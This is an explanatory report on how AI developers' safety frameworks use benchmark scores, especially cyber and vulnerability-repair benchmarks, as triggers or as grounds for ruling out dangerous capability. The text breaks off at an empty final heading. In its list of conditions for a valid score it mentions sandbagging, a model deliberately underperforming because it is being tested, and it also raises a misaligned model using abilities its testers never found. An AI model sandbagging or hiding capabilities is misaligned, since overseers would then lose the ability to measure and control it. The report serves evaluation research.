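# Benchmark success rates as thresholds or bounds on dangerous AI capability

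## What a score can show: triggers, lower bounds and upper bounds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing and comparing AI models. The model attempts every task under the same conditions, and a program usually marks the attempts. The success rate is the share of tasks the model completed. Developers publish success rates with most new models, mainly to show how useful they are. In the last few years, developers have also used success rates as evidence on whether a model has become dangerous.

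Much of that second use concerns computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended, such as hand over private data. An exploit is code that an attacker writes to take advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about. Defenders also look for vulnerabilities so they can fix them. Vulnerability repair means removing the flaw while keeping the program able to do its job, since anyone can remove a flaw by deleting the feature that contains it. Testers often work from a proof of concept (PoC), an input that shows a vulnerability is real, usually by making the program crash.

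A language model on its own only produces text. A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read, edit and execute code by itself. The software around the model, called its harness, provides the tools, instructions and memory. On a repair task, the agent might open the source files, run the PoC, see the program crash, edit a few lines and try again. A repair benchmark contains many such tasks and counts how many the agent gets right.

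Repair is defensive work, so it may seem odd to consult a repair score about danger. The reason is that the skills overlap. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), points out that a model able to identify a weakness can help an attacker exploit it or a defender patch it first. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.)

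Developers publish safety frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. The research organisation METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve companies with such a framework. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards.

### Two thresholds in words

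OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" (complete attacks on systems with decent defences) or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

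There are also two ways to meet the Critical threshold. A model with tools meets it if, with no help from people, it can find zero-days of every severity and write working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also meets the threshold if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it only a high-level goal.

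OpenAI may not release a High model until it has safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still applied the Critical wording to the model Astra, although OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had announced two weeks earlier that the framework would change.

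Neither threshold specifies a percentage, a number of systems or a benchmark. Somebody has to decide what counts as "reasonably hardened", which vulnerabilities are "operationally relevant" and how many systems make "many". Other companies' thresholds are similar. Several depend on whether a model gives attackers "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about what those adjectives require.

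Companies care about harm in the world, but they cannot release a model onto a hospital network to measure the damage. Testers instead use proxy tasks, which are safer, simpler tasks that they hope correlate with the dangerous ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives an example from biology. Nobody can test whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but testers can check whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesise a pathogen.

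A developer needs a way to relate a numerical test result to a capability threshold described in words. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds", levels of performance on automated tests that it picks in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. Such a level can serve as a trigger, meaning a score that, once reached, obliges the developer to act, for example by running fuller tests.

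### One score, two inferences

Suppose a developer tests a coding agent on a benchmark of 100 vulnerabilities, and the agent repairs 30 of them. The developer has set its trigger at 50%, so the score triggers no action. What has the developer learned about the model?

Each of the 30 successes shows that the model can do that task, unless something went wrong in the marking. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, say that a completed task "conclusively establishes" the capability, and that the completed tasks together form a lower bound, meaning that the model has been shown to be at least that capable. Finding a better harness or better instructions later would not change what those 30 repairs show. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of this kind of testing, also treats what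 testers obtain as an estimate of the lower bound.

The 70 failures are much harder to interpret. Each shows that this model did not make the repair with this harness, these instructions, this many attempts and this computing budget, but another setup might have worked. One successful setup is enough to show that the model can repair a given flaw, but to show that it cannot, the developer would need to know that every setup fails, and the developer has tried only one. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model, and conclude that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound, a level that the model's capability does not exceed. OpenAI itself regards a single round of elicitation (the effort put into getting a model to perform as well as it can) as giving a lower bound.

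On this reading, the agent's result means that it can complete at least 30% of these tasks. Readers can easily mistake this for "about 30%", and then conclude that the model is well short of 50% and so not dangerous. Concluding that a model is below a capability threshold is called a rule-out, and it requires an upper bound. Here that bound would also have to apply to attack, but the benchmark measured repair.

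Developers take this step, or at least reserve the right to. If a model scores below the indicative thresholds on all its automated tests, OpenAI's framework lets the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. The committee does not have to conclude that, and it is supposed to weigh all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were. Still, the same threshold that gives a reason to investigate further when a score is above it can also become a reason to stop investigating when scores are below it.

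Suppose the agent had repaired 55 flaws. This would not show that the model is High either, because repairing programs is different from attacking them, and treating the score as proof of danger would require further assumptions. But a trigger does not need proof of danger. It only obliges the developer to act, for example by bringing in human experts to examine the model more closely, and they may discover that the score was misleading. If a developer mistakenly rules out High capability, however, there may be no further test, and the first sign of the mistake could be an attack.

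A low score can still be useful evidence, depending on how a dangerous model would have done on the same test. A score of 30% is good evidence that a model is not dangerous if a dangerous one would almost certainly have repaired more than half the flaws, but it is very little evidence if a dangerous one might easily have scored 30% too. The developer may never have had a dangerous model to test, in which case it has to argue for how one would have scored.

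Barnett and Thiergart are less absolute than their headline claim suggests. They deny that a failure is strong evidence on its own, but they accept that testers could in principle rule out a danger of misuse by people. The testers would have to be better than any likely attacker at finding ways to use the model, because an ability that no human can draw out is no use to a human attacker. They think that current evaluations fall well short of this standard, and that the argument fails completely for a misaligned model acting by itself, which might use abilities that its testers never found.

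### When "below 50%" could mean "not dangerous"

For the invented developer to get from a score of 30% to a rule-out, four things have to be true.

1. **The score is valid.** The agent really could repair only about 30 of the flaws under the conditions of the test. A faulty checker that rejects good repairs would make the figure too low. So would sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it is being tested.
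2. **Repair tracks attack skill.** Any model good enough at attacking to cross the threshold must also be good enough at repairing to reach 50%. This is partly a claim about how the two skills go together and partly a claim about the number, since nothing in the wording of High or Critical picks out 50% over 20%.
3. **The tools and effort match an attacker's.** The agent in the test had at least as good a harness, as many attempts and as much computing power as the people the developer is worried about. Otherwise the score describes a weaker opponent than the real one.
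4. **The tasks cover the danger.** Coverage is how much of the capability in question the benchmark's tasks sample. If the worrying ability is finding unknown flaws, and every task hands the agent a flaw that somebody else has already found, then the agent could fail most of the tasks and still have the worrying ability.

Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. A benchmark with flawless marking and a huge computing budget cannot rule out a danger outside its tasks, and a benchmark with perfect coverage cannot rule out a danger if the agent had a poor harness.

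A poor harness or a narrow set of tasks also matters far less once a trigger has gone off. If the agent scores 55% despite them, the developer has all the more reason to run fuller tests. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, is a partial exception because it inflates scores and can set off a trigger when the model has merely memorised the repairs. It is less worrying for a rule-out. If a model had seen some of the answers and still scored only 30%, it has, if anything, less skill at these tasks than the score suggests.

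### False alarms and missed dangers

The developer can make two kinds of error. In a false alarm, the score reaches the trigger but the model is below the capability threshold. In a missed danger, the model is above the threshold but the score stays under the trigger. OpenAI says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall", which would limit both errors. High precision means that most models that reach the trigger are above the threshold, and high recall means that most models above the threshold reach the trigger.

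On any given benchmark, a developer has to trade missed dangers against false alarms. If the developer lowers the trigger from 50% to 25%, the agent that scored 30% now sets it off, as does every other model that scores between the two marks. Some of those may be dangerous models that the old trigger would have missed, and others will be harmless. Only a better test can reduce both errors at once. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates models. Every new model then sets off the trigger, so the developer learns nothing from the result.

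OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how much time and computing power precautions take, whether or not the alarm behind them is false. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, partly because of a security incident and partly because of early signs that Astra might be Critical. It estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI also warned that the extra checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. If the alarm is false, defenders have lost time with a tool that could have helped them close real vulnerabilities, without becoming any safer.

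Missing a danger is much worse than pausing unnecessarily. By "severe harm", OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. It also sets thresholds only for capabilities whose harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A company can lift an unnecessary pause within weeks, but nobody could undo these harms in time. This is a strong argument for setting triggers low.

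This does not mean that thresholds should be set at zero. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The dilemma applies fairly well to companies too.

When OpenAI has been unsure whether a model reaches a capability threshold, it has recently chosen to treat the model as if it does, at the risk of a false alarm. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold but could not rule it out. It gave the same reason, this time about the Critical threshold, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

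Under this policy, a company treats a model as dangerous until it can rule the danger out, so any decision to release the model without extra safeguards depends entirely on ruling out the danger, which is the weaker of the two inferences. To skip the safeguards for the agent that scored 30%, a developer would have to defend all four conditions, and the 20-point gap between the score and the trigger would not support any of them.

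## How safety frameworks use benchmark scores

OpenAI's framework uses benchmark scores as indicative thresholds. Other developers use scores in several other ways, including to decide when a company must start testing or may stop. Most companies avoid naming a percentage. When METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025, it identified only Magic's and xAI's as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Those two companies use their scores for quite different purposes.

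### A coding score that sets off danger tests

METR quotes a policy from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, that sets a trigger of 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. If a model exceeds 50% at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before releasing the model or developing it much further. If the tests are not ready by then, Magic must halt development until they are.

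LiveCodeBench's contest problems have little to do with breaking into computers. One of Magic's descriptions of a dangerous cyber capability is that the model cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new zero-days at least tenfold, which a LiveCodeBench score doesn't measure. Magic uses the score only to decide when its models are good enough at programming that it must build proper tests. This seems a reasonable way to save effort for a company that, according to METR, had not yet trained and released a frontier model.

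The halt is the strongest part of the rule. Without it, Magic could cross the threshold, announce that it was working on the tests, and keep training.

A model that scores 45% does not trigger the commitment. Magic therefore assumes that a model that fails more than half of these problems poses none of the dangers its policy covers. This is fairly plausible for cyberattacks and for automating AI research, since both rely heavily on programming. It is less obvious for biological weapons, which Magic also lists as a possible concern.

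### Anthropic's checkpoint

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. The agent gets a report and the project's code, edits the code, and succeeds if the code then passes unit tests, which are small programs that check whether parts of the software work correctly. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers vetted the tasks to remove vague reports and unfair tests, with three developers checking each task. Epoch AI still estimates that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors.

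In 2025 Anthropic turned the hardest of these tasks into a checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports on the new models' abilities and safety tests. It defines the checkpoint in words, as a model's ability to complete on its own a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, its ASL-3 Security Standard, a stricter set of protections against theft of the model, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. The company was worried about AI systems that work autonomously and speed up AI research, and the checkpoint was not directly about cyberattacks.

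To measure it, Anthropic chose 42 valid tasks that would take a software engineer more than an hour, by the benchmark's estimates. A model crossed the bar if it solved more than 50% of them on average over ten runs. Anthropic repeated the test for Claude Opus 4.5 later in the year, with 45 tasks and ten runs.

| Model | Tasks | Needed to cross the bar | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42 | more than 21 | 16.6 | 40% |
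| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42 | more than 21 | 15.4 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | more than 22.5 | 21 | 47% |

All three models scored below the 50% bar. This gave Anthropic more information than a score below an arbitrary 50% would have, because its policy required a model to "reliably complete a majority" of the two-to-eight-hour tasks, and a majority means more than half. The test tasks could also be shorter than the ones in the threshold, so a model that failed most of them would presumably fail most of the longer ones too. However, an average score doesn't measure reliability. A model that solves every task half the time has the same average as one that solves half the tasks every time, but only the second solves any of them reliably.

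Claude Opus 4.5 was also only two tasks short of the threshold. If Epoch AI's error rate held for the hard tasks, two to four of the 45 would be faulty, about as many as the gap. Anthropic says it picked valid tasks, so it may already have removed the faulty ones, but a two-task gap is still weak evidence about the model's capability.

In the first card's second checkpoint test, the model had to write an efficient program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic set the threshold at a 20% success rate. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so both exceeded it. Anthropic called the test saturated and "no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation", but did not conclude that the models had reached the checkpoint.

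This is defensible, because a developer can design a test so that a low score is reassuring and a high score only removes that reassurance. But a company that sets two thresholds and retires the one its models cross must then rely on the other, and by the time of Opus 4.5 the SWE-bench tasks were the only checkpoint test on Anthropic's list. This mattered little for Opus 4, because Anthropic released it with ASL-3 protections anyway, mainly because of biological risks. It released Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2 standard.

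Models soon exceed thresholds like these. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) reports that scores on the whole of SWE-bench Verified rose from roughly 60% at the start of 2025 to around 80% for the leading models a year later, and then to 93% for Anthropic's Mythos. The whole benchmark is easier than the hard subset, but a developer that relied on either would have to keep replacing its test.

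Anthropic had no equivalent bar for cyberattacks. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company repeats that its policy sets no formal cyber threshold at any level, and the card for Opus 4.5 gives the reason. Anthropic was unsure whether a single cyberattack could do catastrophic damage, by which it meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, since no past attack had. It tested its models' attack skills all the same, without saying in advance what score would oblige it to do anything. (Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026.)

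### Presuming a model safe by comparison

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, compares its model with another model rather than with a set percentage. In the passage that METR quotes, G42 first runs its model on open-source and in-house benchmarks relevant to the danger. If the model does worse on the open-source benchmarks than another organisation's model that testers have found to be "definitively below the capability threshold", G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. If these first tests cannot rule out the danger, G42 runs in-depth ones.

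G42 rules out a dangerous capability when its model scores lower than one that another organisation has "definitively" found to lack that capability. The company only needs to know which of the two models did better, so it doesn't have to decide what percentage a dangerous model would get. But the method depends on the other organisation's judgement, and if that judgement is wrong, G42's conclusion may be wrong too. A definitive finding is also hard to reach, because testing cannot establish a firm upper bound on capability. The choice of benchmarks matters as well, since a model trained mostly on security work might do worse than a general-purpose model on a broad coding test and still be better at carrying out attacks.

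The rule is most useful to companies some way behind the leaders. Once the leading developers say they cannot rule out a danger, their newest models no longer qualify for the comparison, and G42 has to use older, weaker ones.

METR's website hosts a template policy, the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, for developers in this position. It also treats staying below a "General Capability Threshold" as a reason to consider a model safe, but this is one of several conditions, all of which the developer has to meet. This seems sounder, since a model can lag behind in general and still be unusually good at one thing.

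Developers also compare new models with their own earlier ones to decide whether to repeat full testing. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes, a new model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had received one. This meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) on automated tests in risky areas, or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation. Otherwise no further testing was necessary, although a senior official could order it. Because Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully tested, rather than the last one it had released, a series of small improvements would eventually trigger a new assessment. The South Korean company Naver aims to assess its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold.

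The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a developer could first use the computing power that went into a model to decide whether it needs attention, then run benchmarks on it alongside a reference model to see whether its abilities have materially changed. The Forum would use computing power only for the first step because it is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger.

### Screening before closer tests

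Microsoft uses a "leading indicator assessment". METR reports that the company runs it during pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), after pre-training, and before release. Microsoft then repeats it at least every six months to catch improvements from new tools or further training. Any model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment, which rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, using levels that Microsoft describes in words.

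Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" to identify when a model may reach a capability threshold before the next full assessment. An alert threshold can be based on test results, expert opinion or other information, so it need not be a score. When a model reaches one, Google works out how close the model is to the capability threshold and plans a response.

If Google decides that the model is still far from the dangerous capability and its risks are acceptable, it may respond by changing the alert threshold. Some freedom to do this is necessary, because a threshold set too low would otherwise trigger an alert for every later model. But it also means that the same company receives the alert, judges it false and resets the threshold. Google can also adjust its alert thresholds when progress is so fast that they no longer leave a sufficient safety margin, and it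 acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its safety framework, is much more specific and sets a numerical cut-off for cyberattack skills. Testing starts with simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. Meta sorts the challenges into categories and measures "pass@10", the probability that the model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If the model stays below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the model's cyber risk is "moderate or lower" and does not require more realistic tests. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and will not deploy the model as planned until it has faced harder tests.

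Meta infers safety from a score below a threshold, as the developer with the 50% trigger wanted to do. Meta's inference is much stronger, partly because it tests attack skills directly and does not have to infer them from repair skills. The challenges are also easy, with a single target and few defences, so a model that could take over a company's network ought to do well on nearly all of them. Allowing ten attempts makes a high score even easier to reach. A model with a 13% chance of solving a challenge on any one attempt has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten. A dangerous model would have to be unusually bad at simple puzzles to score below the threshold. This could happen if its strength were reading large amounts of source code and the puzzles required other skills, but that is a narrower worry than the ones about a repair score.

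To confirm a "high" rating, Meta looks for successes on much harder tasks, such as completing at least one realistic end-to-end attack on a corporate-scale network within ten attempts without setting off standard alarms, or producing working code that exploits a critical vulnerability in popular software. Meta treats either success as a lower bound on capability, which is the safer inference. However, the framework is not quite consistent about how many successes are enough. It introduces these examples as signs of "reliable and consistent success", but a model that succeeds once in ten attempts is not succeeding reliably or consistently.

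Under Meta's provisional "high" rating, a model that does well on the simple tests is treated as dangerous until harder tests show otherwise. This is the reverse of G42's presumption, and it means Meta cannot gain anything by delaying the harder tests.

### Limits on what a model will do

xAI's numbers look like capability thresholds but measure something else. With the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the company built a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. METR quotes the rule that xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. xAI has a second limit for honesty. A benchmark called MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie, and xAI's limit is a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2.

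A model that knows a great deal about nerve agents could pass the first test by refusing to answer, and one that knows almost nothing could fail by attempting every question, so these scores give neither a lower nor an upper bound on capability. They show how well the safeguards work, which matters most once a model has dangerous knowledge to withhold. The limits also vary a lot in strictness, and a model that lied in 45% of the MASK cases would pass.

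Meta also has refusal targets. In one illustrative example, a model above "moderate or lower" risk is tested on a benchmark of questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. It must refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get round its safeguards.

xAI gives no figure for cyberattacks. It relies on its general policy of refusing harmful requests and cites outside assessments in which its models performed worse than a human professional at attacks that chain many exploits together.

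### Do any frameworks use repair scores?

No published framework appears to use a vulnerability-repair benchmark as a trigger. METR's survey quotes rules from all twelve companies, and none of those rules includes such a benchmark. Meta's newer procedure for rating cyber risk and Google's account of its alert thresholds don't include one either. Some of the other companies have revised their frameworks since the survey, so this is less certain for them.

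The closest cases are the general coding tests, especially SWE-bench Verified, because its tasks involve repairing code. However, most of these tasks are repairs of ordinary bugs, and Anthropic used them to judge how well a model could work by itself.

Meta has its own repair benchmark, AutoPatchBench, but does not use it to decide whether a model is "moderate" or "high". AutoPatchBench is part of CyberSecEval 4, Meta's suite of security tests, and measures whether a model can fix vulnerabilities. Meta's framework mentions it as one of the tools the company is creating to help software makers stay secure as AI gets better at attacking.

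Meta also promises to study how much a highly capable model would help defenders compared with attackers. A repair score could be relevant there, although Meta does not say that it will use one. A high score would then count in favour of giving people access to the model, the opposite of what a trigger does.

Anthropic similarly separates tests of repair from tests of dangerous capability. The table of contents of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card lists a test of "triage and patching" under general cyber evaluations. It lists the advanced risk evaluations for Anthropic's safety policy under a separate heading, which includes no patching test.

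The Frontier Model Forum has published a table of nine public benchmarks that its members cite in their reports on models.

- Two of the nine have three members citing them: Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges (Amazon, Anthropic and Meta), and SWE-bench Verified (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI).
- Each of the others has one: CVE-Bench (OpenAI), CyberGym (Anthropic), CyberSecEval 4 (Meta), SecBench (Microsoft), and CTIBench, CyberMetric and SECURE (all Amazon).

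The Forum labels all nine as "offensive cyber benchmarks". This is a loose description of SWE-bench Verified, which contains no attacks, and of CyberSecEval 4, which includes a repair test. The label suggests that developers already treat general coding skill as a sign of attack skill. Elsewhere in the report, the Forum gives SWE-bench Verified as an example of a benchmark that companies could use to judge whether a particular threat is feasible. But the table shows only that developers cite these benchmarks, which is a much weaker commitment than promising to act on the results.

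Developers can test attack skills directly, as Meta does, which may be why repair benchmarks have no formal role so far.

### Weighing the evidence together

The members of the Frontier Model Forum have reached what it calls a preliminary consensus that a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, so developers should decide using several tests and other kinds of evidence. The Forum also lists abilities that would be strong indicators if the model were significantly better at them than existing tools. The list includes planning attacks, discovering zero-day exploits, writing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without help, but not repairing vulnerabilities.

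Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, similarly warned against treating the score on any one benchmark as an exact measurement of a model's abilities, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had just succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of the institute's test suites.

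Looking at more than one test helps most when the tests have different weaknesses. If a developer runs ten benchmarks with the same poor harness, all ten scores will be too low for the same reason, and their agreement will look more convincing than it should.

The Forum also admits that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough, so each company has to decide after it has seen the results. It is much harder for a company to promise in advance how it will weigh ten results against one another than to promise more tests if a model scores above 50%.

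### Numbers or judgement?

The main argument for numerical thresholds in safety frameworks is that developers have to choose them before seeing the results. A company that has set a threshold of 50% cannot easily decide later that 55% is fine, but it could argue about what "significant help to attackers" means. Outsiders can also check a number. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that vague terms like "significant" make it harder to compare safety benchmarks across companies.

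Developers may still rely on judgment when a benchmark has a numerical cutoff. On one suite of Anthropic's research tasks, a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, while a higher score would call for closer scrutiny. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. Anthropic surveyed 18 of its technical staff, none of whom thought the model had that ability. Based on the survey and their impressions of the model's work, Anthropic concluded that it was still below the capability threshold.

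Anthropic did what it had said it would do and published the score. But the score only prompted a closer look, and people then used their judgement to decide the rest. The score was also not very stable. Anthropic reported 0.365 for Claude Sonnet 4 on this suite in its May 2025 card, but 0.403 for the same model in the Sonnet 4.5 card. That difference is more than nine times the margin by which Opus 4.5 crossed the threshold.

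Microsoft says in its framework, which METR quotes, that it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while understanding of these risks is still developing. The history of SWE-bench Verified supports this reasoning. A company that had permanently set a percentage threshold on that benchmark in early 2025 would have found the leading models bunched near the top within about a year.

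A fixed threshold gives developers a reason to influence the score. They can train a model on material close to the test, or put little effort into a test on which a high score would be inconvenient. Meta tries to prevent the first problem by keeping certain risk tests away from the teams that train its models.

A trigger based on general coding benchmarks is harder for a company to avoid than one based on cyberattack benchmarks. High coding scores help sell a model, so a company has little reason to hold back on LiveCodeBench or SWE-bench Verified, but it may well have a reason to hold back on a test of cyberattacks. However, the company learns less about the danger from a coding trigger.

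When a framework relies on a company's judgement, outsiders can rarely tell whether the company has judged well. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%. The criteria cover risk management as a whole, not only thresholds, and the standard is deliberately high, but the result still gives little reason to take a company's judgement on trust.

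The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives guidance under the EU's AI Act, requires the companies that sign it to define risk tiers by what a model can do. According to the text that METR reproduces, the tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Companies must also run lighter tests at set points in a model's life and fuller tests depending on the results, much as Microsoft and Google do. A sample policy on METR's website, the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), also has capability tiers and fixed points for lighter and full testing.

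A threshold can be "measurable" without being a percentage. A company could say that a model reaches a tier when it completes one realistic network attack, and anyone who watched the test could tell whether it had. "Meaningful uplift" seems less likely to qualify unless the company also said how it would measure it.

California's SB 53 is less demanding because it does not say that thresholds must be measurable. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, which "may include" several tiers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This is a much smaller scale of harm than OpenAI uses. When developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and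 the results.

SB 53 also requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. This makes a published number more binding, because a company that wrote "we will halt above 50%" and continued at 55% would clearly have broken its own framework. The requirement may also discourage companies from publishing numerical thresholds, since vague ones are harder to violate. The EU's demand for measurable tiers encourages specific thresholds, at least for companies that have signed the Code.

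## How a vulnerability-repair benchmark produces its score

No company appears to have set a threshold on a vulnerability-repair benchmark. Researchers have built several, and the best agents now score above 80% on some and above 90% on others. Anyone using such a score as a trigger, or as reassurance, would first need to know what counts as a successful repair. Benchmarks differ a lot on this, and changing how repairs are graded can move the same agent's score by almost 40 percentage points.

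### Rebuilding an old flaw

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a fairly typical vulnerability-repair benchmark, takes its tasks from real flaws in open-source C and C++ programs. In these languages, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should never access.

The team began with 38,201 entries from a public database of vulnerabilities. The first filters removed most of them, often because the bug report had too little detail, and left 898 candidates. AI agents then tried to recreate each flaw. One agent compiled the old version of the program, another found or wrote a PoC that made it crash, and a third extracted the fix from the developers' past changes. The agents succeeded on 200 flaws, at an average cost of $0.87 each. Two of the researchers inspected all 200 by hand. They deleted fixes that were revealed in the bug reports and corrected 17 tasks whose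 patches did not apply or did not work.

Each finished task comes in a container, a sealed software environment that holds the vulnerable program with the right compiler and libraries, so every agent starts from an identical copy.

For a repair task, the agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw, a working PoC and a crash report. The crash report comes from a sanitizer, a tool that monitors a program's use of memory and reports any misuse. It includes a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed. The average program has 482,000 lines of code, but the average historical fix changes only 17 of them, so the agent's main problem is to work out what to change and where. (SEC-bench also has a separate task in which agents must write the PoC themselves, and they did worse on it.)

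When the agent has finished, a marking program applies the agent's patch, compiles the patched code and runs the PoC again. The agent passes if the code compiles and the sanitizer no longer reports the flaw, and nothing else counts towards the score.

An agent scores zero if it produces no patch, a patch in the wrong format, a patch that breaks compilation, or a patch that leaves the crash in place. Only the last is clearly a failure to repair the flaw. In the 2025 tests, 62% of the failures by OpenHands, an open-source harness, were patches in the wrong format. Many of those zeros may reflect flaws in the harness more than a lack of skill.

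### Two benchmarks for other languages

A sanitizer can detect memory errors, but a web application may reveal another user's password without producing any error. Benchmarks for such flaws therefore need a test written for each case.

Wang, Liu and Xiao (2025) wrote these tests for *CVE-Bench*, which covers 509 flaws in 120 popular Python, Java, JavaScript and PHP projects. (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known flaws.) Each test follows the steps an attacker would take to exploit the flaw, and the agent passes if the test shows that its patch fixed the flaw. Depending on the setting, the agent gets a description of the flaw alone, with the file that contains it, or with both the file and the exact function. The best result was about 21%, which GPT-4 achieved on the Python flaws with all of this information, using a harness called SWE-agent.

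An unrelated benchmark, also called CVE-Bench, tests whether agents can exploit flaws in web applications. Lee and colleagues added symbols to the name to distinguish the two. The Frontier Model Forum's list of "offensive" benchmarks includes a CVE-Bench, cited by OpenAI, that is almost certainly the exploitation benchmark. A CVE-Bench score in a model report could measure either defence or attack, so readers should check which benchmark it comes from.

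*PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,000 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python programs, but provides containers for only 230 of them, so only those 230 allow a test that runs the patched program. A patch has to pass a security test, which tries to trigger the flaw, and unit tests of the program's ordinary functions. SWE-agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the security test on 61 flaws but passed both kinds of test on only 53 of the 230 (23.0%), the paper's best result for a single attempt. Adding the unit tests lowered DeepSeek-V3's count from 53 to 41. Scores were much higher when models could see why a patch had failed and try again. With ten rounds of this feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 134 flaws.

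### From 34.0% to 97.3%

In the 2025 SEC-bench paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands had the best repair score, 34.0%. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of SEC-bench.

These scores come from different sets of tasks. The 34.0% score is for the original 200 tasks, all from CVE records. Shen and colleagues used a set of 300, which also includes flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds generated inputs to open-source programs to find crashes.

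The change of tasks can't explain much of the rise, though. A score of 97.3% on 300 tasks means Codex failed eight. If the original 200 tasks are all still in the set, and all eight failures were among them, Codex would have passed 192 of the 200, or 96%.

The model, the harness and the budget also changed, and a large part of the improvement is surely real. But Shen and colleagues point out that the score could also have risen because the model had seen some of the fixes in its training data, and because SEC-bench accepts patches that stop the crash without repairing the flaw.

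### Memorised patches

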